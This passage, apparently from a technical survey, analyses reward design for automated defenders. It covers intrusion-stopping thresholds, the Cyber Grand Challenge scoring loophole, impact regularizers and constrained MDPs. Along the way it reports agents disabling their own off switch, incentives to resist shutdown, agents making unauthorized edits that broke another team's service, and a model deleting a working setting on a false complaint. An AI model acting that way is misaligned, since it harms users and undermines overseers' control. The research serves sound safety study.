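Customers reach the service through a gateway that an attacker can also use. At each step, the defender either continues or takes the next "stop" from a fixed list. In the test network, the first stop revokes user certificates, the second blocks suspicious addresses, and the third closes the gateway to everyone, which ends both the intrusion and the service.

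With only one stop available, the rewards per step are:

| Choice | No intrusion | Intrusion under way |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1 | 1 − 10 = −9 |
| Stop | 0 | 12.5 |

An intrusion has a 1 per cent chance of starting at each step, so it starts after about 100 steps on average. If the single stop closes the gateway, a defender that closes it immediately scores 0. One that never closes it earns about 100 points on average before the intrusion and then loses 9 points per step indefinitely. A defender that always knew when an intrusion began would close the gateway at that moment and score about 112 on average.

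In this model, intrusions start at random, so the defender cannot invite one to earn the reward for stopping it. If the defender could do so, the reward would be risky.

In practice, the defender sees only security alerts and login attempts. From these it calculates b, the probability that an intrusion is under way. Suppose b is 0.01 and a burst of alerts arrives that is 20 times as likely during an intrusion as in normal traffic. By Bayes' rule, b rises to

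(0.01 × 20) / (0.01 × 20 + 0.99) ≈ 0.17

If a similar burst arrives at the next step, b rises to about 0.81. A defender that stops when b reaches 0.5 would wait after the first burst and stop after the second. One that stops at every alert would have interrupted the service after the first burst.

Hammar and Stadler proved that, with one stop, there is an optimal policy in which the defender stops exactly when b is at least a threshold α. The immediate advantage of stopping over continuing is 22.5b − 1, which rises with b. The threshold also depends on the reward or information the defender can expect from waiting.

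With several stops, each has its own threshold, and the threshold is at least as high when fewer stops remain. The defender therefore needs at least as much confidence to close the gateway as to revoke certificates. This result requires an extra condition, which holds, for example, if higher alert counts are always stronger evidence of an intrusion.

The learning algorithm searches directly for the thresholds. It repeatedly runs two simulated episodes with slightly different thresholds and adjusts them towards whichever set scored better. The learned policies prevented nearly every intrusion and seldom stopped before one began. They also scored much better than a policy that stopped at every alert.

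The defender was more likely to stop too early against stealthier attackers, whose alerts looked much like normal traffic. The rewards for service were the same, so these unnecessary interruptions came from weaker evidence, and better detection would help more than changing the weight on service.

The episode ends once the defender has taken its last stop, so the model covers when to close a gateway but not when to reopen it. Hammar and Stadler also note that their attacker follows a fixed plan and that the defender chooses only when to act, not which action to take.

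### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In 2016, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven automated systems attacked and defended software without human help. Each system received programs with unknown security holes. It could replace its own copies with repaired versions and write attacks on its competitors' copies.

The people who designed the scoring describe it in *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018). They recognized that a program that does nothing is perfectly secure, so they also measured whether each program still worked. The score for each service was:

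score = availability × security × evaluation

The evaluation score rewarded successful attacks on other teams. The availability score was determined by the worse of two results, functionality (how many functional tests the replacement software passed) and performance (how much extra time, memory and file space it used).

DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set* explains how to calculate the extra resources a replacement program uses. If the original program needs 1 second of processor time and its replacement needs 1.2 seconds, the overhead is 1.2 / 1 − 1 = 20 per cent. Growth in file size was divided by four, so a file 40 per cent larger counted as 10 per cent overhead. Only the largest overhead affected the score, and in the final the first 5 per cent carried no penalty.

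When a team replaced a service, that service also scored zero for the round, while competitors examined the new version. Price and colleagues wanted this penalty to reflect the high cost of downtime in real organizations and to discourage teams from constantly replacing their programs.

Some teams responded by putting off repairs or by never replacing the same service twice. One team generally made a repair only after a successful attack, and then kept the replacement even when it had zero availability, apparently because of a bug. Another replaced almost every service whether or not anyone had attacked it. When a replacement performed badly, sometimes because an unrelated service had slowed the machine, the team's system restored the original, vulnerable program.

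Waiting to repair a service was often sensible under these rules. Apart from points for attacking others, a working service scored 2 points in a round without a successful attack and 1 in a round with one. If a repair works perfectly, a team that makes it in advance loses 2 points in the replacement round. A team that waits loses nothing if no attack succeeds and 3 points if one does, 1 in the round of the attack and 2 while it makes the repair. Waiting is therefore better on average unless the chance of a successful attack exceeds two-thirds. Competitors proved only 20 of the 82 sets of programs vulnerable, or about 24 per cent, and Price and colleagues conclude that repairing services only after an attack would have scored higher.

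The performance measure also had a loophole. Some programs were so small that one extra page of memory could reduce their availability to zero. To leave room for repairs, the organisers padded the programs with an embedded PDF document and a calculation that checked it, neither of which was needed for the service. Teams removed the padding and used the time and memory they saved for general-purpose defences, although the organisers had wanted repairs aimed at particular flaws. Users would have lost nothing from its removal, but the measured performance improved.

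Fear of the penalty also discouraged teams from filtering network traffic, which was a legitimate defence. Most did not try it, and some said afterwards that they could not predict how much a filter would slow their services. One team wrote attacks that left the victim's machine running an endless loop. This could slow the victim's other services and lower their availability scores, but the organisers did not measure whether it did.

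### A team that did nothing

The security researcher fuzzyll (2016) used the published score data to calculate how a team that never repaired or attacked anything would have done in the final.

| Entrant | Total score |
|---|---|
| Mayhem (winner) | 270,042 |
| Xandra | 262,036 |
| Do-nothing entrant (calculated) | 258,500 |
| Mechaphish | 254,452 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 |
| Galactica | 247,534 |
| Jima | 246,437 |
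| Crspy | 236,248 |

An entrant that did nothing would have come third and won $750,000. Mayhem itself did nothing for about the last 30 of the 96 rounds because it was receiving data too late.

fuzzyll gives two caveats. The calculation relies on the organisers' published results, which fuzzyll could not fully check against the scoring rules. It may also overstate the do-nothing score, because an attack that failed against repaired programs might have worked against an entrant that repaired nothing. Such an entrant would also have given its competitors an easy target, which could have raised their scores.

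In the qualifying event a year earlier, doing nothing scored zero. The organisers tested every replacement against attacks they had prepared, and the security factor was zero unless the replacement blocked at least one of them. The table gives scores per service and leaves out the final's multiplication by 100.

| Strategy | Qualifying event | Final, per round |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the program with one that does nothing | 0 | 0 |
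| Leave the original program running | 0 | 2, or 1 after a successful attack |
| Perfect repair, no attacks on others | 2 | 2, but 0 in the replacement round |
| Perfect repair and successful attacks on all others | 4 | 4, but 0 in the replacement round |

The availability factor ruled out shutdown in both events. The do-nothing policy became attractive in the final because the security factor started at 1 instead of 0 and only competitors' attacks could lower it. The organisers had dropped their prepared attacks because they expected them to stop working once teams repaired their programs. Price and colleagues now say that including those attacks might have encouraged more defence.

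fuzzyll still considers the design sound and blames the high do-nothing score on the difficulty of the task and the limits of the systems. A perfect system would have scored 568,800, more than twice as much as the winner, so the rules did leave plenty of room for skill. But they also made an unsuccessful repair more expensive than no repair, and for systems at that level doing nothing was a strong choice.

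An availability term can therefore rule out shutdown without making a useful defence the best policy. In the server example, if the only choices are on and off, raising w above the break-even weight makes doing nothing the best policy instead of shutdown. Under attack, serving only known customers does better than either over a wide range of weights because it removes most of the risk. If serving only known customers left a breach chance of 0.2 instead of 0.01, it would score −2 − 0.6w and would not be the best choice at any weight. Shutdown would be best for w below 3, and staying fully on would be best for w above 3.

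The best trivial policy therefore depends on the whole score, including how it measures harm, and on what else the agent can do. Price and colleagues recommend calculating in advance how teams that do nothing, only defend or only attack would score. These scores may also depend on the opponents. Over the whole final, a do-nothing entrant would have scored 284,400, more than the winner's total, if no attack had succeeded, and 142,200 if every service had been successfully attacked in every round.

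## Penalties for side effects

An availability penalty works only if the designer has thought of the service and can measure it. Impact regularizers are meant to prevent harms that nobody has listed. They penalize the agent for any change to the world, on the assumption that people have already arranged most of it the way they want. Switching off a company's server changes a great deal, because orders stop, staff cannot log in and many other goals become unattainable. A penalty on change might therefore deter the agent from switching it off, even if the designer never mentioned service.

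Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the general form:

reward at step t = task reward − λ × d(sₜ, bₜ)

Here sₜ is the current state, bₜ is the baseline state, d measures how much they differ, and λ ≥ 0 sets the penalty's weight. In the server example, the task reward is the safety objective, which subtracts 10 for each breach.

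### Baselines

Three baselines are common:

- The starting state is the state of the world when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

The starting state is the easiest baseline to compute, but it makes the agent responsible for changes it did not cause. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, show this with a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer, who eats it. Eating is irreversible, so the agent can avoid a penalty by taking the dish off the belt, which the paper calls interference. A network defender with this baseline would have a similar reason to stop an operator from taking a server down for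 maintenance.

The inaction baseline removes that incentive, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it creates another, called offsetting. In a second example, a vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end and break unless the agent lifts it off, which earns a reward. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore does best by collecting its reward and putting the vase back on the belt.

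*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent this. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, when it acts, and the rescued vase then becomes part of the baseline.

On its own, the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, it also breaks in the baseline. Both groups therefore use inaction rollouts, which simulate several steps of doing nothing after the agent acts and after it skips the action, and compare the results.

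### Relative reachability

A simple way to measure deviation is to ask how hard it would be to return to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᵣᴺ]

where N is the number of steps from x to y and γᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γᵣ = 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0.

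The difficulty of returning, 1 − R(sₜ; bₜ), is a poor penalty because any irreversible change brings it to its maximum of 1. An agent that has broken one vase could break a hundred more at no extra cost. Relative reachability instead averages the loss of reachability over all states:

d(sₜ; bₜ) = (1/|S|) × Σₛ max(R(bₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

|S| is the number of states. Each broken vase puts more states out of reach, so each adds to the penalty. States that become easier to reach do not reduce it.

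### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) considers goals instead of states. The designer supplies n auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest expected return that any policy could get on auxiliary goal i after action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. In the version that Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested, the reward is

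R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The 2019 version instead divides the sum by a scale, such as the total return attainable after doing nothing.

Random goals can help because many goals depend on the same things. Breaking a factory's machines hampers almost any use of the factory, including the one the designer intended but failed to specify.

The formula penalizes gains in attainable return as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from disabling its own off switch. If people are about to turn the agent off, doing nothing leaves it unable to pursue any goal. Disabling the switch preserves its ability to pursue them all, which is a gain compared with doing nothing. But when the protected system is off, the formula also penalizes the agent for restoring service.

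### The price of a reversible outage

Suppose the designer of the example server uses AUP with a discount factor of 0.9 and service as the only auxiliary goal. This test favors AUP, since the designer has named exactly what matters.

A policy devoted to service could get a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 units from a running server. If the agent switches the server off, the server delivers nothing in that step, but that policy could restart it in the next, so the attainable total falls to 0.9 × 10 = 9.

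| Action | Attainable service | Attainable service after doing nothing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off a running server | 9 | 10 | λ |
| Leave it off | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Restart it | 10 | 9 | λ |

The agent therefore receives the penalty λ only once for switching the server off, however long the outage lasts. Switching it off avoids an expected breach penalty of 0.5 at every step, which adds up to 5 after discounting, so the agent shuts the server down whenever λ is below 5.

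That threshold also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. The penalty is the same for any discount factor γ, but the saving is 0.5/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99 the designer needs λ above 50. A weight on lost service applies at every step of the outage, so it only has to exceed 0.5, whatever the discount factor.

A high λ can also cause loss of service, because it penalizes restarting the server after a shutdown. Suppose λ = 6, which keeps the server on in normal times, and an attack raises the breach chance to 0.3 for ten steps. Staying on would lead to about 19.5 in discounted breach losses, so the agent accepts the penalty of 6 and switches the server off. When the attack ends, restarting would incur another penalty of 6 and bring back the ordinary risk of breaches, so the server stays off. Even a task reward of 1 per unit of service would not change this, since running the server would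 then gain 0.5 per step, or 5 in total, which is less than the penalty for restarting.

AUP tracks whether the server could provide service, not whether it does, because Q-values describe what the best policy for a goal could achieve, and the agent does not follow that policy. A working server that is switched off can still provide 9 units out of 10. Inaction rollouts do not help, because someone could still restart the server after any number of idle steps. Counting the service delivered during an endless rollout would raise the penalty for switching off to 10λ, but it would also turn the regularizer into a measure of availability.

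Better auxiliary goals would not help either. Turner and colleagues proved that if an agent can move between two states in at most k steps each way, the states' values differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) for any goal that scores every state between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and k = 1, the limit is 1, and the difference for service is already 1.

The penalty grows the longer service takes to restore. If service can return no sooner than k steps after the shutdown, the attainable service falls from 10 to 10 × 0.9ᵏ.

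| Earliest return of service | Loss of attainable service | Agent leaves the server on if λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 steps | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 steps | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| 20 steps | 8.8 | 0.6 |
| Never | 10.0 | 0.5 |

For a permanent shutdown, λ has the same effect as an availability weight, because the agent receives the penalty for all the lost service at once. With λ = 1, the agent would not destroy the server but would switch it off and never restart it, even though users would lose the same service either way.

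The result also changes if the baseline is always a running server. If the penalty compares the current state with the starting state, when the server was on, the agent is penalized λ for every step of an outage and can end the penalty by restarting the server. The server then stays on whenever λ exceeds 0.5. The inaction baseline gives the same result if the server would have kept running by itself. If it would have crashed, the agent is penalized while the server runs, so an agent that has saved the server has a reason to take it down again.

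Relative reachability penalizes a reversible outage even less. The server has two states, on and off, each one step from the other. When the agent switches it off, the reachability of "on" falls from 1 to 0.9, so the penalty, averaged over both states, is 0.05λ. The agent leaves the server on if λ exceeds 10 with a fixed baseline, or 100 with the stepwise one. Without discounting, both states remain fully reachable, so the outage carries no penalty at any λ.

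### Tests in gridworlds

Researchers first tested these penalties in gridworlds, small simulated boards on which an agent moves from cell to cell. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes one in which a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. A performance score that the agent never sees subtracts 10 points if the box ends up in a corner and 5 if against a wall.

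Krakovna and colleagues used this board along with the sushi and vase examples. They trained agents for 10,000 episodes with each combination of baseline and deviation measure, and rescaled performance so that 1 was the intended behaviour and 0 was the harmful one. The results for discounted relative reachability were:

| Board | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
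| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Vase | 0.98 | High | 0 | High |
| Box | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

A poor baseline did more harm than no penalty on two of the three boards, while the stepwise baseline worked on all three. For each penalty on each board, the researchers tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and used the hidden performance score, which a designer would not have, to pick the best one. The results show that a suitable weight existed, but they don't show that anyone could have found it without knowing which side effects counted.

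Turner and colleagues ran five similar tests in 2019, with 30 random auxiliary goals. The agent had to avoid trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling its own off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
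| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| AUP, penalty on losses only | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| AUP, full version | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The full version had a perfect model of its environment and looked nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test for much the same reason that the example server goes offline. Its penalty compared only the next step. A policy for staying active could still disable the switch one step later, so the penalty registered a difference of 1 instead of the value of the whole future.

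When the penalty weight λ was too large, the agent's policy was to do nothing. Reaching the goal ended the episode, and with it the chance to pursue any auxiliary goal, so the scaled penalty was λ and the net reward was 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the net reward was negative and the agent never finished its task.

### SafeLife

Gridworlds of this kind have a few dozen states. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. There are also fragile green patterns nearby, but its reward doesn't depend on whether it harms or preserves them. The side-effect score measures how much the final positions of the green cells differ from what they would have been without the agent.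 Agents trained only on the points did their tasks well but caused large side effects.

In 2020 Turner and colleagues applied AUP to four SafeLife tasks. Random auxiliary goals would have been too hard to learn among billions of states, so they trained a small network to compress each view of the board into a single number and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. They compared the agent with one trained by the same algorithm, PPO, without the penalty.

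| Task | Reward compared with PPO | Side effects compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns amid random growth | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red patterns | About equal | About 75% |

An agent given a cruder penalty, which counted every cell that differed from the starting state, caused fewer side effects than AUP on two of the static tasks but earned less reward. On tasks with random growth, where the board changes by itself, it usually earned no reward.

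These are good results for a penalty that contained no information about green cells, but they varied considerably. In separate runs on the easiest building task, the same settings left just over half of PPO's side effects instead of 28 per cent. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the agents' training boards, and side effects tended to rise with the number of different boards. Using four or eight auxiliary goals instead of one did not help, which surprised them. When they raised the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

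None of these tests involved a service that the agent could suspend and later resume. The crate cannot be moved out of the corner, and most destroyed green patterns cannot be restored. Reachability and attainable utility measure this kind of permanent harm best.

### Language-model agents

Computing Q-values for every auxiliary goal is impractical for an agent that edits code or answers email. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, therefore replace them with any scores that other evaluators can give to an action, such as a smaller model's rating of how safe it looks. The penalty for action a in state s is

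Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where qᵢ is the score from evaluator i and a₀ is a cautious default action. The agent picks the action with the highest value of its own score minus λΔ. An evaluator could score the service that users receive, so this version can register a reversible outage that AUP would price at almost nothing.

In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) penalized a specific side effect among cooperating agents. Two agents worked on separate tasks in a shared code repository. One needed a change to a file that the other owned, and the rules required such requests to go to a reviewer, who had become unavailable. The owner often made the change anyway as a favour. The obvious way to make it broke a service belonging to an absent third team, although a safe alternative always existed.

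The researchers then tried a penalty for favours that harmed the absent team. They also tried reporting failures afterward, with either a list of all recently edited files or the exact edit that caused the failure. Each condition covered 200 tasks. The last two columns below follow from the published rates.

| Condition | Favours per 100 tasks | Share that did harm | Harmful favours per 100 tasks | Harmless favours per 100 tasks |
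|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 77.5 | 43.9% | 34.0 | 43.5 |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5 | 24.1% | 17.0 | 53.5 |
| Report of edited files | 82.5 | 25.5% | 21.0 | 61.5 |
| Report of the harmful edit | 87.0 | 20.7% | 18.0 | 69.0 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours but also reduced help, and the share of requesting agents that completed their tasks fell from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. But most of the improvement came from agents choosing safer changes, since harmless favours became more common. Naming the harmful edit prevented almost as much harm and left agents more willing to help. When the researchers told agents in a related test to edit only what their own task required, all favours stopped, including harmless ones, and the agents that needed a change could no longer finish their work.

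Another approach blocks destructive actions instead of penalizing them. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, studied agents that received a false complaint about work they had done correctly. The agents' files could not show whether the complaint was true, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. In one case, a manager blamed a website's certificate settings for an error. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol recognized that no replacement certificate existed but deleted the setting anyway, which took the site's secure service offline.

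Mao and colleagues tested three safeguards on two models, each running in four agent programs. The first was a written rule requiring the agent to find new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work. The second was a gate that held back each destructive command until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed the command a second time. The third activated the gate only when the agent seemed to be accepting false blame or ignoring evidence.

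| Safeguard | Runs that damaged correct work |
|---|---|
| None | 41.9% |
| Written rule | 13.2% |
| Gate on irreversible actions | 11.9% |
| Gate activated by warning signs | 10.8% |

Every complaint in the benchmark was false, so a gate that blocked every change would have scored perfectly. The figures do not measure how often these safeguards would prevent a necessary repair or shutdown.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measured how blocking commands that are hard to undo affects task performance. Its gate looks up each proposed command in a handwritten catalogue of ways to undo it, scores the undo sequence from 0 to 1 by its weakest step, and blocks the command if the score is below 0.8. The paper tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task reward rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. One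 of the weaker models improved from 0.291 to 0.473 on airline tasks, while the strongest fell from 0.383 to 0.173 on retail tasks. Task reward does not measure the harm that the gate prevented, so a lower reward may sometimes be worth accepting.

A gate based on reversibility has the same weakness as AUP. Switching a server off has an exact inverse, so the catalogue would give it a high score and the gate would allow it.

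### When doing nothing is dangerous

Both the inaction and stepwise baselines treat doing nothing as harmless. Leike and colleagues warned in 2017 that this fails when the default outcome is bad, and Lindner and colleagues consider it a fundamental problem for any task that needs continuous control. An agent driving on a motorway will probably crash if it does nothing. Wainwright and Eckersley point out that such an agent might conclude that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive option. Krakovna and colleagues add that on a winding road, where the car would crash without steering, the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it too.

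The stepwise baseline favours service when the protected system is a server that runs by itself, and it increases the penalty for a protective shutdown. For a car or a delivery robot, it favours an outcome with no service and perhaps no safety.

For a server under attack, the bias towards leaving things alone is manageable if a partial response exists. Suppose the chance of a breach stays at 0.3 indefinitely. Leaving the server fully on leads to a discounted loss of 30 from breaches. Serving only known customers leads to a loss of 1 from breaches plus a penalty of 0.6λ, and switching off incurs a penalty of λ. The partial response is best for any λ between 2.5 and about 48. These limits are ten times those for the availability weight in the same attack, because the penalty for change applies only once.

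One reply is to replace inaction with a default that experts know to be safe. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" for the car, but they concede that such a default is hard to define without referring to the task. Lindner and colleagues agree that expert-designed defaults can work, though designing them takes time and is not always feasible.

Overman and Bayati allow the default to be the action that does least harm on some known measure. This solves the problem of the car, but it can bring back the problem of shutdown. If the measure counts only breaches, the least harmful action for the server is to switch it off, and the penalty then applies to keeping it running. They prove that once λ is high enough, the agent always takes the default action. Their method also raises λ after each observed loss, so a run of breaches would push the agent towards switching the server off.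 The measure of harm must therefore include lost service, which the designer had hoped to avoid specifying.

### Harmless changes and the choice of weight

Impact regularizers also penalize good and bad changes alike. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that runs a chemical plant and earns a reward for output. It is penalized for the mass of waste the plant releases, compared with a plant that is not operating. Some reactions produce harmless oxygen, and others produce smaller amounts of toxic waste. With a high λ, the agent keeps the plant shut, and with a low λ, it runs the plant but may choose the toxic reaction because it produces less waste. No value of λ makes the agent run the plant on the harmless reaction, as the designer wants. The regularizer causes the shutdown failure here because its baseline is a plant that is off.

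AUP can avoid this if some auxiliary goals reflect what people value, such as clean water. But the designer then has to specify those values, and can get them wrong.

Highly sensitive environments cause a related problem. If small actions change the weather or the exact timing of traffic, every action looks like a large deviation, and the agent does nothing unless the penalty weight λ is very small. With such a small λ, it may also ignore serious harm. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, instead of comparing two particular courses of events, so that ordinary random variation cancels out. They knew of no working version in 2021. The SafeLife side-effect score similarly compares distributions of states, but Wainwright and Eckersley intended it for testing rather than training.

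Offsetting is also sometimes desirable. An agent that opens a front door to go shopping should close it afterwards, or the wind may knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the future breakage when it opens the door and gains nothing by closing it. Restarting a server after an attack is the same kind of repair. Krakovna and colleagues proposed returning to the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays completed, so that it would not undo its own work. Lindner and colleagues object that this reward could outweigh later side effects, that many tasks have no final state, and that an agent rewarded for every further step has a reason to resist being turned off.

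Designers often choose λ by starting with a value so high that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent behaves well. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range can be so narrow that lowering λ in fixed steps skips it, and the agent goes straight from inaction to harm. They suggest that the agent ask the designer for guidance when the penalty is large. The second confirmation in Mao and colleagues' gate works this way. It would also catch a reversible shutdown if the designer put the off switch on the list of actions that need approval.

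## Constraints on safety or on service

Availability penalties and impact regularizers combine everything the designer cares about in one score. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the agent instead maximizes one quantity while keeping the others within limits. Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is the standard account of the theory.

### Cost limits and feasible policies

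A CMDP adds one or more costs to an ordinary Markov decision process. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, define the expected cost of a policy π in the same way as its expected return:

J_c(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

Here c₀, c₁ and so on are the costs at each step. Every cost has a limit d, and a policy is feasible if J_c(π) ≤ d for all of them. The feasible set contains all such policies, and the agent looks for the one with the highest expected return, J(π). If the set is empty, the designer has to relax a limit. A floor on service also fits this form, since "at least 0.9 units of service" means "at most 0.1 units of lost service".

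The designer must choose which quantity to optimize and which to constrain. Most research on safe reinforcement learning trains agents to maximize task performance under a limit on harm. For a protected system, this means maximizing service under a limit on breaches. The designer could instead minimize breaches while requiring a minimum level of service. If the designer limited breaches but kept the safety objective as the reward, shutdown would still be the best policy.

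### The example server solved both ways

Let u be the share of time that the example server is on. The server delivers u units of service and has 0.05u breaches per step. The last column shows what each solution is worth to a designer who values a unit of service at 1 and a breach at −10.

| Problem | Limit | u | Breaches per step | Worth per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize service | At most 0.05 breaches | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
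| Maximize service | At most 0.02 breaches | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Maximize service | No breaches | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimize breaches | Service at least 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.45 |
| Minimize breaches | No floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a limit of zero, shutdown is the only feasible policy. The same result holds in supervisory control theory when no breach may ever happen.

Shutdown always satisfies a limit on breaches, so the agent keeps the server on only because service is now the reward. Requiring a minimum level of service rules out shutdown, however dangerous or worthless the service is. If a unit of service were worth only 0.2, the designer would want the server off, but a minimum of 0.9 would force the agent to keep it on, at a loss of 0.27 per step.

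### Random policies and delayed shutdowns

In this example, a policy that always takes the same action in the same state keeps the server either always on or always off. To reach u = 0.4, the agent can switch the server on with probability 0.4 at each step. If it can count steps, a fixed schedule of two steps on and three off does equally well.

Mixtures of this kind are typical of CMDPs. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) describes a policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time that it spends in each state taking each action. Any weighted average of two occupation measures is the occupation measure of some policy, and rewards and costs are linear in the occupation measure. A CMDP with finitely many states and actions is therefore a linear program. With one limit, the best policy can often mix a policy that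 exceeds the limit with one that stays below it.

Users would probably dislike a server that switches on and off at random. Nothing in the problem above discourages this, so the designer would need to add a penalty for switching.

A more serious problem is that discounting can let a server meet the floor and then shut down permanently. With γ = 0.9, a server that is always on delivers a discounted total of 10 units, so a floor of 0.9 per step becomes a floor of 9 in total. A server that runs for 22 steps and then stays off delivers 10 × (1 − 0.9²²) ≈ 9.02 units. It satisfies the floor with almost the same discounted number of breaches as a server that is on 90 per cent of the time, so an agent that can count steps has practically no reason to prefer the policy the designer wants. With γ = 0.99, the permanent shutdown comes after 230 steps. A floor under the long-run average of service rules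 this out, because a finite period of service at the start does not raise that average.

### Multipliers and penalty weights

The usual way to solve a CMDP is to turn the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight. For one cost, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ × (J_c(π) − d)

where λ ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier, the price of one unit of cost. For any fixed λ, maximizing L is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty.

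For the example server with at most 0.02 breaches per step, L = u − λ(0.05u − 0.02). If λ is below 20, L is largest when the server stays on, and its maximum is 1 − 0.03λ. If λ is above 20, L is largest when the server stays off, and its maximum is 0.02λ. The maximum is lowest at λ = 20, where it equals 0.4. This is also the most service that the limit allows, so the duality gap, which is the difference between these two values, is zero.

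Paternain and colleagues proved that the duality gap is zero for CMDPs in general if rewards are bounded and at least one policy strictly satisfies every constraint (Slater's condition). The result was not obvious, because expected return is not a concave function of the policy and such problems often have a gap. The proof uses the convexity of the set of occupation measures.

Limits and penalty weights therefore describe the same trade-offs. A multiplier of 20 means that one breach counts as much as 20 units of service. The ratio is the same at the break-even availability weight, where a breach counts for 10 and a unit of service for 0.5.

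But a weight alone may not identify the right policy, as with an availability penalty, because every value of u gives the same score at λ = 20. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) examines what agents cannot learn from weighted rewards and rules out non-convexity as the cause, since the duality gap is zero.

The relation between limits and weights can also be very uneven. Suppose the server is always under the attack described earlier. The chance of a breach is 0.3 when the server is fully on and 0.01 when it serves only known customers, which provides 0.4 units of service.

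| Limit on breaches per step | Best policy | Service per step | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Off half the time, known customers half the time | 0.20 | 40 |
| 0.02 | Known customers 97%, fully on 3% | 0.42 | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | Known customers 69%, fully on 31% | 0.59 | 2.1 |
| Above 0.3 | Fully on | 1.00 | 0 |

Every limit between 0.01 and 0.3 has the same multiplier. A designer trying different weights would see the agent jump from serving only known customers to being fully on, while a limit can produce anything in between. Paternain and colleagues note that the relation between weights and limits is not trivial and that limits are often considerably simpler to specify.

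Harm below the limit carries no penalty, so the agent uses its full allowance. With a limit of 0.02, it does this by serving everyone 3 per cent of the time. Compared with always serving only known customers, this gains about 0.02 units of service per step and adds 0.01 breaches. For a designer who considers a breach as bad as losing ten units of service, the net loss is about 0.08 units per step.

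In practice, the agent's policy is usually a neural network, which can only approximate the best policy. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network can match any policy to within ε, its occupation measure can differ from that policy's by up to ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε when γ = 0.99. The theorem assumes a single environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the duality gap is positive when the transition probabilities are uncertain and zero when they are known. Even without a gap, a limit and a weight that agree at one breach rate can lead to different behaviour at another.

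### How training can end in shutdown

A feasible and useful policy may exist without the agent finding it. Most algorithms alternate between improving the policy for the current multiplier and updating the multiplier:

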